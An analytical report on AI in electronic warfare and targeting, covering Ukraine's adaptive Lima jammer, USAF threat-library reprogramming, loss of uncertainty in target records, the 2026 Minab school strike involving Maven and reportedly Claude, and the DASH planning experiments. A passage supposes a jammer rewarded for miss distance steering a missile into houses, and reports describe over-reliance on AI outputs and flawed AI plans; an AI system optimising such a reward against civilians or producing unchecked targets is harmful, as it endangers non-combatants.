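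A soldier starts Lima by hand. In the case the Journal describes, he entered a camouflaged hut and turned four keys after receiving a warning of ballistic missiles. A person therefore decides when to transmit, and computers generate the signals. Larger adjustments have taken much longer. At the end of 2024, Night Watch discovered that Russian weapons had antennas that could reject jamming from particular directions. The unit and the manufacturer spent three months working on a new version, Lima Quant, whose algorithms find ways to overcome such antennas.

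Russia then went from four antennas per weapon to eight, 16 and eventually 32, each time in response to a Lima update. In principle, a set of antennas can block signals from one fewer direction than it has antennas, so the maximum rose from three directions to 31. The Russians learned from every successful technique what to fix next. The US Air Force has the same worry in peacetime and limits realistic practice in the open because adversaries could watch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Spectrum Warfare Wing Looks to Build Up Personnel*. A jammer that learns by experiment could reveal several techniques in one flight, including some that its owner was saving for a more important target.

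Jamming can also hurt people on the jammer's own side. Ukrainian officers told the Journal that Lima sometimes interferes with their own drones. Around the time the two missiles fell, many phones in Kyiv showed their users' location as Peru. Anyone relying on a phone for directions, possibly including an ambulance crew, would have been lost.

The most serious side effect is that jamming can push a missile or drone towards a civilian area. Suppose a missile is heading for an army depot and a false signal moves it 3 km to one side, into a residential district. If the jammer is rewarded for how far a missile lands from its target, this outcome earns a high reward. To prevent this, the designer has to include a map of populated areas and a prediction of where the missile will fall, which may be poor once the missile is out of control.

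Lost intelligence is easier to overlook. Once a jammer blocks an enemy headquarters' radio, an analyst who has been listening to it hears nothing useful, and the headquarters may then move to a channel the analyst can't find. The jammer can't take into account that the radio was more useful left alone unless someone supplies that information.

A designer can subtract points from the jammer's score for each of these harms, much as *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* does for detection. But the jammer can't measure its effect on a friendly receiver any better than on an enemy one. If friendly units don't report interference during the mission, the penalty stays at zero and the jammer's training treats the technique as harmless. For protected frequencies, a fixed limit that a commander sets in advance is safer than a penalty because it works without feedback.

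### Testing a system that changes after release

A recording is enough to test a classifier, whose labels don't change the signals it receives, but not an adaptive jammer, because a recorded radar can't react to jamming. Rohde & Schwarz's *Cognitive electronic warfare*, which introduces a webinar based on Haigh's book, calls for automated closed-loop testing, in which the simulated radar responds to the jammer and the jammer responds in turn. Rohde & Schwarz sells test equipment and so has a commercial interest in this recommendation, but adaptive jammers do need such testing.

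Haigh argues for testing the learning process because the model that testers examine will change during the mission. Haigh wants tests of the speed and stability of learning, how the system copes with surprises and varied data, how much computing it needs, how well users can understand it, and how its performance changes over time. Training data are traditionally meant to be accurate and complete, while a system that has to keep learning needs data that are varied and representative.

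Testers could keep one radar mode out of the training data and introduce it halfway through a simulated mission. They would count how many attempts the jammer needs to find a technique that works, and record the worst thing it does along the way. Then they would bring back the familiar radars to check that the jammer can still handle them. One jammer may adapt after five attempts but forget much of what it had learned, while another takes 12 and forgets nothing. Testing the finished model against only the new mode would not reveal this difference.

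The order in which a jammer encounters radar modes also matters, because what it learns from one affects its next choice. Ten modes can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, so testers can try only a sample. If they run 300 missions and see no harmful action, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful missions is below about 1%. That figure holds only for missions like those in the test, and an opponent will look for a different kind. Some of the simulated radars should therefore fake their reactions to jamming, so that testers can measure how many false successes it takes to mislead the jammer.

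Fixed limits are easier to verify. If a separate filter blocks transmissions on certain frequencies or above a certain power, engineers can test the filter by itself, whatever the jammer has learned. They can't verify the jammer's effects this way, because a false navigation signal may obey every limit on frequency and power and still send a missile towards houses.

Testing also has to continue in service, which air forces can find difficult even with equipment that doesn't learn. In 2023 Koslov said that the Air Force unit that checks EW readiness had no way to assess the F-35, because the aircraft's requirements had not called for one. "We can't continue to build capabilities that are un-assessable," he said, according to Breaking Defense. With a learning jammer, the crew would need to know both whether it works and what it has learned since the last check.

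One solution is to restore the tested version of the jammer's software after every landing. The air force then knows what is on each aircraft, but the jammer meets the same radar the next day without what it learned the day before. If each jammer keeps what it learned, none exactly matches the version that passed the test. A reprogramming centre could instead collect the records from every flight, test the useful lessons, and send them to the whole fleet in the next mission data file, but the aircraft would have to wait for each update.

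## Updating threat libraries within hours

In September 2023, Colonel Joshua Koslov set his unit, the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida, the goal of sending out an updated threat library within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat. The wing used to update F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers every three months, he told reporters, including one from Breaking Defense. People can still test a threat library before anyone depends on it, but a shorter process leaves less time to find faults, and every aircraft that loads a faulty file repeats the same mistake.

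### From a new signal to a new file

Suppose an enemy radar switches to a mode that isn't in any library. An aircraft records the pulses with its receiver, and its unit sends the recording to a reprogramming centre. Analysts there decide whether the signal is new, which radar it comes from, and how each friendly EW system would respond to it. Programmers then write a new mission data file for each type of aircraft, test it in the laboratory and sometimes in flight, and recommend it to the headquarters responsible for those aircraft. Once the headquarters authorises the file, each unit downloads it and loads it onto its aircraft.

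Under the Department of the Air Force manual of 2021, the centre and the headquarters can change tactics, change the hardware or leave the system alone instead of producing a new file. The centre tells units what to do in the meantime, and a crew can start using temporary tactics long before programmers finish a file.

Vedula and colleagues asked people who worked on each step how long it took. The table gives their estimates for the US Air Force and shows where AI could help.

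| Step | Best case | Typical | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Noticing an unusual signal while the aircraft is nearby | Waiting for the radar to transmit within range |
| First analysis | Up to 1 hour | 1–4 days | Sorting pulses and comparing them with known signals | Deciding what an unmatched signal is |
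| Sending and storing the data | Minutes | 4 hours | Selecting what to send | Limited bandwidth and secrecy rules |
| Describing the emitter for EW systems | Days | 1 month | Finding related records and fitting a model | Filling gaps in the evidence |
| Writing the mission data file | Up to 1 week | 6 months | Drafting entries in each system's format | Engineers' review |
| Testing the file | Hours | No separate estimate | Generating test signals and comparing results | Time on real equipment |
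| Loading the file | 48 hours | 72 hours | Very little | Notifying units and working on each aircraft |

The best case is an emergency update for one threat, when staff drop their other work. Vedula and colleagues warn that speeding up a single step may not help much, because the work then waits at the next one.

Sending the data may be the hardest step to speed up in a war. Koslov expected terabytes of data and said in 2023 that the Air Force couldn't yet move that much from the front quickly enough. At 100 megabits a second, one terabyte takes about 22 hours to send. Software on the aircraft could select the most unusual 1%, which would take 13 minutes. But if the software mistakes the new mode for a familiar one, it will leave that mode out, and the analysts won't know to look for it. The aircraft should therefore keep the full recording so analysts can check it later.

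The data also arrive in different formats. During the Bamboo Eagle 25-1 exercise, the wing worked on converting data from several types of aircraft into a common format, according to Air Combat Command, which oversees the wing. The problem returns at the end of the process, because EW systems measure different properties of a signal and need different entries for the same radar.

### When the three hours start

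In June 2024, nine months after setting the goal, Koslov said that more than half of the wing's roughly 70 EW systems could meet it (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). The starting point for measuring the time may have changed, though. In 2023 it was when a pilot detected the threat, but Breaking Defense's report on the 2024 claim counted from when the wing received intelligence about the threat.

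Suppose a pilot detects a new radar at 9:00 and lands at 11:00, and the data reach the wing at noon. The wing releases a file at 15:00, and the squadron finishes loading it at 17:00. The wing has met a three-hour goal, but eight hours have passed since the pilot detected the radar. A commander who hears that an update takes three hours should ask which events mark the start and end of that time.

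Koslov said an Air Force instruction required the three hours. The 2021 manual sets a goal of 24 hours for emergency changes and 72 hours for urgent ones, both counted from when someone has validated the need for a change. A fighter wing's supplement, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN10-703_51FWSUP* (2026), still builds on that manual.

The wing itself made the 2024 claim after an internal exercise called Rapid Raven, and Koslov didn't say which systems met the goal. His successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, described the exercise as a test of how fast the wing could go in "crisis mode", according to DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming, Air Force spectrum warfare commander* (2024). Speed in a crisis exercise doesn't show how many updates the wing could produce in a war. If one team needs three hours for each new radar mode and ten appear on the first night, it finishes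 the last update after 30 hours. Koslov had accepted this limit in 2023, when he said only the most dangerous threats would get a three-hour update.

AI may have contributed little to the improvement. Koslov and other officers largely credited simpler procedures, and said that relaxing secrecy rules can sometimes save a lot of time. In December 2024 Fenner looked for automation tools at a trade show but was "not sold yet", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. The first tool he wanted would pick out unusual signals in data that had already reached the centre. Engineers were presumably still doing much of that work by hand six months after the wing said it could update most of its systems in three hours.

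The same article mentions a US Navy announcement that one of the wing's squadrons had halved the time it took to produce files for the Marine Corps' F-35s, saving days, which implies that the files still took days. These may have been routine updates, but in a war the wing would want the F-35's data more than any other aircraft's, so it matters whether the F-35's files are among those that take three hours.

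Later reports don't settle the question. In September 2025, Fenner said the wing had in some cases halved the time it takes to reprogram waveforms, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). The waveforms are meant to disrupt an opponent's systems, so the figure applies to electronic attack rather than threat libraries. In March 2026, the wing showed visiting commanders how it validates and verifies mission data files, but the official account, DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026), gives no update times.

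Fenner has declined to replace the three-hour goal with another target, because people who reach a target tend to think they have done enough. He has a point, but a unit without a target is harder to hold to account. A speed target should come with an error target, because a wing that cuts its average time from six hours to three while doubling the number of faulty files may not have helped the crews.

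### Telling a commander what risk remains

When time is short, the wing's solution is a process called Agile Integrated Reprogramming. *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* (Aronson, March 2023) explains that the process shortens the usual technical review and uses a Mission Data Risk Matrix to show commanders how much risk remains. A separate part of the process finds secure military and commercial links for sending the file. One of the wing's squadrons tried parts of the process under simulated combat conditions in exercises from Black Flag 22-1 to Red Flag 23-1.

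Aronson doesn't explain what the matrix rates or who accepts the risk. The 2021 manual partly answers the second question, although it doesn't mention the matrix. The reprogramming centre recommends a file, the headquarters authorises it, and the unit's commander makes the final decision on what to load. The centre must also explain the consequences of loading the file and of not loading it. If the matrix fits into this arrangement, engineers describe the risk and a commander accepts it.

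This division is sensible for risks to the commander's own aircraft but works less well for risks to other people. A file that makes a jammer respond to the wrong signal could block a neighbouring unit's radios, and a squadron commander may not know which frequencies that unit uses. The headquarters should decide on such risks.

A risk matrix normally combines how likely a fault is with how much harm it would do. For a mission data file, the centre should also state in the rating which test it skipped. Suppose one new file adds a radar in a band that nothing else uses, and another widens an existing entry until it comes close to a friendly radar. Both might be rated "medium" because the centre had no time for a flight test. But a fault in the first would probably leave the crew no worse off, while a fault in the second could make them jam their own side. A commander can reduce the second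 risk, for example by switching off automatic jamming near friendly forces, but only if the centre explains it.

Under the manual, the centre already postpones one check in an emergency. Before releasing a new file, it normally tests whether the file works with the equipment that maintenance crews use to load and check EW systems. In an emergency, it runs this test after release. If the equipment then reports a false failure, the centre can tell the crews to ignore it. This is probably the right check to postpone, because a false failure usually wastes maintenance time rather than leading to the loss of an aircraft. However, crews who have learned to ignore one fault message may also ignore a real one.

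### A correct update that stayed on the ground

Even a good file is useless until someone loads it. Koslov described a Red Flag exercise in which a unit of older fighters "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat that wasn't in its mission data files. An intelligence team sent the data to the wing, which returned a new file in time for the next mission. The unit didn't know about the update, so its crews flew with the old file and lost again. They then loaded the new one, and the threat didn't defeat them the next day.

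Koslov told the story to show that units needed practice, and it is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence that the new file works, because the crews could also have learned from their two defeats. AI would not have prevented the second defeat, since the analysis and programming were finished in time.

The usual procedure makes such a mistake easy. Vedula and colleagues found that units received a generic notice, then had to fetch the update themselves and judge whether it applied to their aircraft and region. Many had only a few intelligence staff, often junior and without access to important databases. The message that releases a file is "authorization, not direction", according to the manual, so a unit that misses it keeps using the old file.

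Leaving the decision to the unit has advantages, because its commander may know that the update is for a radar on another continent, or that loading it would keep aircraft on the ground when they are needed. A headquarters can also issue a standing authorisation, which lets units load new files without waiting for separate approval each time but doesn't ensure that anyone notices them.

The remedy is to treat delivery as complete only when a unit has loaded the file or declined it. Before take-off, a crew could compare the file's version number with the latest authorised one. The Air Force's SERENE BYTE drill tests both communications with headquarters and a wing's ability to load updates, according to a local Department of the Air Force instruction. A useful version of the drill would start without warning and measure how many aircraft take off with the right file.

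### Reprogramming at the centre or at the front

Koslov wanted to keep the specialists together at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. F-35s in a war with China would be scattered across the Pacific, and there aren't enough experts for every island. A single jamming pod might not pick up an unfamiliar signal often enough for analysis, but a centre can combine recordings from many aircraft. A new capability is also "not good if you just get it into one pocket", Koslov said in the June 2024 webcast that Losey covered.

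The weakness is communications, because an opponent will try to cut the links between the aircraft and Florida, and an update that takes three hours to write may then take days to arrive. Fenner told DefenseScoop that he was reconsidering whether all reprogrammers should stay in the continental United States, because some might have to work where they can keep the data moving. He also hoped machines would eventually take over some of the work, so that fewer people would need to go.

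The US Army combines the two approaches. Brigadier General Ed Barker, who managed its EW equipment programmes, said in 2024 that its reprogramming organisation could "make adjustments at the edge" as threats changed, and that it had to revise its responses every 24 hours. According to Breaking Defense, the Army also has a central EW hub in Georgia and has received Pentagon money to test better ways of getting raw data there. The outlet has since reported that the Army is turning to AI to reprogram radio-frequency waveforms at the front.

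Changing a jamming waveform at the front is easier to justify than changing a threat library, because the crew may be able to see that a new waveform isn't working and go back to the old one. If a new library entry labels a dangerous radar as harmless, the crew sees nothing unusual until the radar guides a missile.

One safety advantage of local updating is that a mistake stays local. A reasonable compromise would let a front-line unit add a temporary entry for a new signal but not delete or weaken an existing one. The entry would expire after a day or two unless the centre tested it and sent it to everyone. The unit would probably get some extra false alarms, but it couldn't silence a warning that already works. These entries would also be much easier to check than equipment that reprograms itself in flight, because a person can read each one.

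### One wrong entry in a hundred aircraft

Suppose 100 aircraft each encounter the same radar once. If each crew has an independent 2% chance of misidentifying it, two crews get it wrong on average, and the chance that more than six do is less than 1%. Now suppose the crews all rely on the same new library, which has a 2% chance of containing the wrong entry. The average is still two, but either all 100 crews get it wrong or none do.

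An air force can usually cope with two mistaken crews, but if a wrong library entry misleads 100, it could lose its first night's operations, and the mistake would recur on every mission until someone replaced the file. The error is also harder to notice than one pilot's misreading, which another pilot may dispute, because aircraft with the same wrong entry all give the same identification, and that looks like confirmation. An opponent who discovers the error can use it against all of them.

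An error in a threat library could spread very widely. In AFA's *Warfighters in Action Col. Koslov* (2023), Koslov said that the wing's reprogramming group handles more than 70 platforms, has links to 27 countries, and reprograms every F-35 in the world. The F-35 claim seems too simple, because according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a laboratory at the same base, staffed by Australian and British squadrons, develops and checks F-35 files for allied countries. A programming error at one laboratory therefore needn't reach every F-35, but a mistake in the intelligence that both use could still get into both sets of files, and into those for other types of aircraft.

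AI may find errors that a tired analyst would miss, but it can also reproduce one error in 70 formats within minutes. When separate teams wrote the entries by hand, one of them might notice that the original description made no sense.

A new entry can also interfere with a working one. Suppose programmers describe the new mode as any signal between 9.2 and 9.4 gigahertz with a pulse every 900 to 1,100 microseconds. A civil weather radar at 9.35 gigahertz that sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds also fits that description. The file passes a test that plays only the new mode, but an aircraft using it then gets a missile radar warning whenever it flies near the weather radar.

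### Finding and reversing a faulty update

Engineers look for this kind of damage with a regression test, which replays signals that the old file handled correctly and checks whether the new one still does. In the example, replaying a recording of the weather radar would reveal the mistake. If the centre has 5,000 recordings and each takes two seconds, one test rig needs almost three hours to play them all, and ten rigs need 17 minutes. Buying test rigs may therefore save more time than buying a better program for writing entries. Vedula and colleagues found that a shortage of computers and other test equipment was already delaying updates.

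If the centre has only one rig, it could use software to choose the 300 recordings most similar to the changed entry, run those in ten minutes, and leave the rest until after release. This finds the most likely conflicts first but misses unexpected ones. The recordings should also come from a different source than the one the AI used to draft the entry. If the AI misunderstood the new radar and generated the test signals from the same misunderstanding, the faulty file would pass.

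Regression tests are useful after other changes too. According to Vedula and colleagues, programmers sometimes add workarounds to a mission data file because fixing the aircraft's own software can take up to two years. When the software fix arrives, the workaround may clash with it, so a file that passed every test last year can become faulty without anyone changing it.

Staged release means loading a new file on a few aircraft first. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the old file is. Suppose the old file doesn't recognise a new radar, so 2% of the aircraft using it are lost on each mission. A correct new file prevents these losses, but with a faulty one 10% are lost. If all 100 aircraft load the new file and it is faulty, the force loses ten on average. If only five load it, the other 95 lose 1.9 on average while they wait, and the five lose another 0.5 on average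 if the file is faulty. Assuming one mission reveals any fault, staging loses fewer aircraft on average only when the chance of a fault is above 20%.

In peacetime nobody is shooting at the 95 aircraft waiting for the update, so the delay adds almost no risk and staging makes sense for nearly every update. In an emergency, staging may lead to more aircraft losses than it prevents. A centre that plans to skip staging in a war therefore needs to have a low fault rate beforehand and to know what that rate is.

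One mission often won't reveal the fault, though. If a false alarm appears on 30% of flights, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five aircraft will encounter it. If it appears on 2%, the chance is about 10%. Crews are even less likely to notice a missed detection, so the centre should compare the aircraft's recordings with what the old file would have reported, rather than only ask the crews whether anything seemed wrong. The first five aircraft should also fly where the relevant radars are. Under the manual, units load combat aircraft when directed and fit training and test aircraft around their existing schedules, so test aircraft aren't the obvious place to begin.

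A rollback returns aircraft to the previous file. It is quick if each unit keeps a copy, but it also removes the entry for the new radar. If the fault is in a different entry, restoring only the old version of that entry is better, provided the centre has tested the combination. In a war, crews might need the temporary tactics again until a corrected file is ready.

The centre also has to know which aircraft carry the faulty file. Under the 2021 manual, a unit has up to 72 hours after loading a file to report it, which was reasonable when updates came every few months. With a three-hour process, the centre could release a file, find a fault and release a correction on the same day, without knowing whether each squadron was flying with the previous file, the faulty one or the corrected one. Koslov told a conference in 2023 that the Air Force would have to "track who has data and who doesn't"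 even when an opponent was jamming its links, C4ISRNet reported. If the correction doesn't reach a unit, that unit's aircraft will keep the faulty file, so the centre should send the correction by more than one route and ask each squadron to acknowledge it.

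## Using intercepted signals to choose targets and plans

Correcting a threat library leaves errors in the reports that crews already filed using it. If a crew reported a weather radar as a missile radar, the wrong name may already be on a headquarters map and could be on a target list a day later. The staff there have more time than a pilot, often minutes or hours, but they usually see a short summary of the signal instead of the pulses themselves.

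### From an intercept to a target

Suppose two receivers, each 20 km away, pick up a radar at the edge of a town at 9:00. The radar should be near the point where their lines of direction cross. If each line has a standard error of one degree, or about 350 metres at that range, and the lines cross at a right angle, the error ellipse is a circle with that radius. If the receivers are closer together, so that the lines cross at 20 degrees, the ellipse stretches to about 1.4 km on either side of its centre.

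Either ellipse has only a 39% chance of containing the radar. To raise that to 95%, the staff have to make the ellipse about 2.4 times as long and as wide, so the 350-metre circle grows to about 860 metres. Two headquarters can therefore draw ellipses of very different sizes from the same measurements, and an officer needs to know which percentage an ellipse represents to judge how accurate the location is.

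The next step is identification. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives an 80% chance that the radar guides missiles and a 20% chance that it controls civil air traffic. The staff look for other evidence, such as a satellite image or a patrol's report, and combine it with the intercept. If the radar seems worth attacking, they nominate it, which means proposing it for the target list with coordinates, a description and a priority. They can also use the intercept in a plan, for example to route aircraft around the radar.

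Meanwhile the radar may have left. If its crew needs ten minutes to pack up and then drives at 30 km an hour, the radar could be 25 km away by 10:00. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it stayed. The chance that the staff have the right radar type, that the radar was inside the 95% ellipse, and that it is still there is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 53%, if all three are independent, but the target list may not show any of these uncertainties.

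| Step | What the staff know | What the next officer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Location | At 9:00 the radar was probably within 860 metres of a point | The point |
| Identification | It is a missile radar with 80% probability | The symbol for a missile radar |
| Combination | Yesterday's satellite image shows a truck nearby | "Supported by imagery" |
| Nomination | There is a 53% chance of finding that radar there | A name, coordinates and a priority |

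### How doubt gets lost

The simplest way to lose track of uncertainty is to leave out the confidence score. A database might have a field for an emitter's type but none for the confidence score or the alternatives. If staff enter 100 emitters identified with a calibrated confidence of 80%, about 20 will have the wrong label, and nobody using the database can tell that all 100 labels are less certain than those identified with 99% confidence.

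Counting the same intercept twice can make staff too confident about a target. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a farmhouse contains an enemy headquarters. An aircraft then intercepts a radio transmission from the farmhouse. Such a transmission is six times as likely if the headquarters is there as if it isn't, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, or 60%. The aircraft also sends the intercept to an allied unit, which includes it in a daily summary. If the staff treat the summary as a second intercept, they multiply the odds by six again and get 36:4, or 90%. If the commander requires 80% for a strike, the staff's estimate now meets that threshold, even though the single transmission supports only 60%.

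The same mistake can make a location look more accurate than it is. If software averages two copies of a location as if they were independent measurements, the calculated error shrinks from 400 metres to 283. Engineers can avoid this with covariance intersection, which doesn't assume independence and leaves the error at 400 metres when both reports are the same, but it loses some accuracy when the reports are independent. A better solution is to attach the original intercept's number to every report that uses it, so the staff can see which reports repeat each other.

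An opponent can exploit this process with false signals. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the US think tank Atlantic Council, lists deceiving sensors among the ways to attack military AI. It also warns that noisy data can flood a decision-support system, which is software that ranks, recommends or summarises for a person who formally decides, and make the situation less clear to a commander. If an opponent sets up a transmitter that imitates a headquarters' radio, three receivers may all report it correctly. Their agreement would be good evidence of the transmitter's location but very weak evidence that a headquarters is there.

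Outdated records are harder to notice because they were once correct. A mobile radar's location can be out of date within minutes, while a record of a building may be good for years. A ten-year-old entry can also look new if an analyst copies it into a new target list and the software stores only the date of the copy. The dates of the observation and the last check need to stay with the record.

### The strike on the school in Minab

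The clearest recent example of an old record leading to a strike comes from the US air campaign against Iran. No published account connects the strike to an intercepted signal, but an outdated emitter record could pass through the same kind of system.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some personnel knew within hours that the US had hit the school. A US official and another source said in March that the initial inquiry also pointed to the US, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia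 Inquirer (2026). UN investigators also attributed the strike to the US and found reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause. Just Security reports that the school building was separated from a neighbouring military base sometime between 2013 and 2016, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, reportedly produced the coordinates without checking whether the data were current. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed painted walls and a soccer pitch.

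According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That information did not reach the people who chose the target almost seven years later.

AI's role is less clear. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, which combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. People involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes before the attack on Iran. They said the school's site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard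 facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and appeared in its output among those recommended for the first day.

The same officials said some personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* bases the claim in its title on its own sources. The accounts are partly compatible, because people left the wrong classification in the database and the software helped them act on it faster.

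A more important disagreement is about warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If no warning about the school appeared, the main problem was that users misunderstood what their software did. If someone overrode a warning, better software would have helped only if it had blocked the target. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing what the platform displayed and who dismissed any warnings.

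The role a language model played is also unclear. The Decoder says that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account shows that the model proposed the school.

Several outlets repeat the finding that over-reliance on AI contributed, but their reports should count as one news investigation, which relies on unnamed officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* both credit Bloomberg, and Palantir's statement in the Hindustan Times article matches the one in the Los Angeles Times word for word. The official report could confirm or correct the finding, but in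 October 2026 The Straits Times reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the official investigation was still going on.

The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the mistake. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some inconsistencies. This suggests software can help with such checks, but knowing how many bad records it misses would be more informative.

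The pace of targeting also affects how many strikes go wrong. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 1% of the records behind 1,000 targets were wrong, 10 strikes would go to the wrong place. Doubling the number of targets without improving the records would raise the expected number to 20.

### Plans produced in seconds

Intercepts also influence plans that start with a confirmed target. Staff who know about a missile radar still have to decide whether to jam, destroy or avoid it, and with which aircraft. In 2025 the US Air Force tested whether AI could speed up this kind of planning in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle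 plans faster than humans can* (2025).

The second experiment, DASH-2, was about choosing weapons for targets. Seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force's battle laboratory, had two weeks to build their software. According to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, developers first watched crews work without AI, then built tools and improved them in trials. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools.

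The task is slow by hand because a crew may need two weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, gives this example in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 such problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem.

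The size of the speedup depends on what is counted. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind DASH, said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. By these figures, the software finished its batch 120 times faster and produced 400 times as many plans per minute. Collins quotes a much lower figure, 16 times faster, from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team. The published accounts don't explain the difference.

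General Claude also told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the weapon or hasn't seen the forecast. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected that a person would have to confirm the plans for the foreseeable future.

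Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but gives no overall share of workable plans. The account gives only one case, in which a change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Out of 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid at 70% and 600 at 90%.

Reading all 6,000 plans at a minute each would take 100 hours, so a crew would look only at the few that the tools ranked highest. The Air Force hasn't published how often the top-ranked plan works, which would be the most useful figure.

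Checking also uses up most of the time that the software saves. If an officer spends one minute checking each plan, the AI's ten plans take about ten minutes to produce and check, and the three human plans take 19. The AI is then less than twice as fast, though the commander has more plans to choose from. If the officer checks only the AI's three highest-ranked plans, the AI is about six times as fast.

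### How many of the plans would have worked

DASH-3, in September 2025, did produce figures for viability. Operators from the US, Canada and the UK, and tools from seven teams, had to produce courses of action, which are sequences of steps that meet a commander's aim. The tasks included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting navy ship. One task was directly about EW and required a plan for gathering intelligence on an unusual electromagnetic signal.

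Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97%. The accounts don't give the other tools' scores. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used the tools, described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions", a good starting point that still needed work.

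The Air Force judged the plans itself. In its accounts, it doesn't name the judges, define "viable", or say whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. This matters because the Air Force hoped to adopt the technology it was testing, and because experts can easily disagree about whether a complicated plan would work. Having outside experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them would be an easy improvement.

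The people were also at a disadvantage, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One fairly junior participant had no experience with EW capabilities. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and people forgot or misremembered some of the material. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could read it. In a war, someone would have to reformat the data again whenever it changed.

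Ohlund said none of the six industry tools was ready for operational use, and producing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. The organisers reported no hallucinations (plausible but invented output). Weather was only partly included, and staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand, so the 97% is poor evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error General Claude described after DASH-2.

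The results are good evidence that software can keep track of fuel, routes, weapons and timing better than tired people facing a new problem. They are much weaker evidence about plans that depend on intercepted signals, because the spreadsheets gave each jammer's and missile's chance of success against a given target, and everyone could treat those numbers as correct. Intercepted signals can be out of date, so an otherwise valid plan may target a radar that left an hour ago. A future experiment could put a few old locations and wrong identifications in the briefing, then count how many plans depend on them and how many of those plans the operators catch.

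### Deep Thought and Asgard Decide

The UK is applying AI to EW data more directly. The defence minister Luke Pollard said that the Royal Air Force uses AI and machine learning on EW data in Project DEEP THOUGHT to support operational understanding and decisions, according to UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*, which cites the UK Defence Journal. The article adds that drones have sharply increased the volume of such data. If so, people can't study every intercept, and which ones the software selects for people to review matters as much as how it labels them.

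Little else about the project is public. Drone Wars UK, the campaign group that published *Killing By Code*, says the Ministry of Defence earlier refused to give it or the national media any details. It isn't known whether DEEP THOUGHT identifies emitters, looks for patterns in their activity or only summarises reports, and the ministry hasn't published error rates. Pollard's description could fit either a harmless search tool or one that nominates targets.

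Pollard also named the Army's ASGARD DECIDE, which combines intelligence, operational planning and data on targets. It appears to be part of Project ASGARD, which Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* describes as a communications and control system that uses AI to connect sensors with weapons such as artillery. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Army* (2025), Pollard said the Army would test the next version in the second quarter of 2026, for operations by a corps (usually tens of thousands of soldiers).

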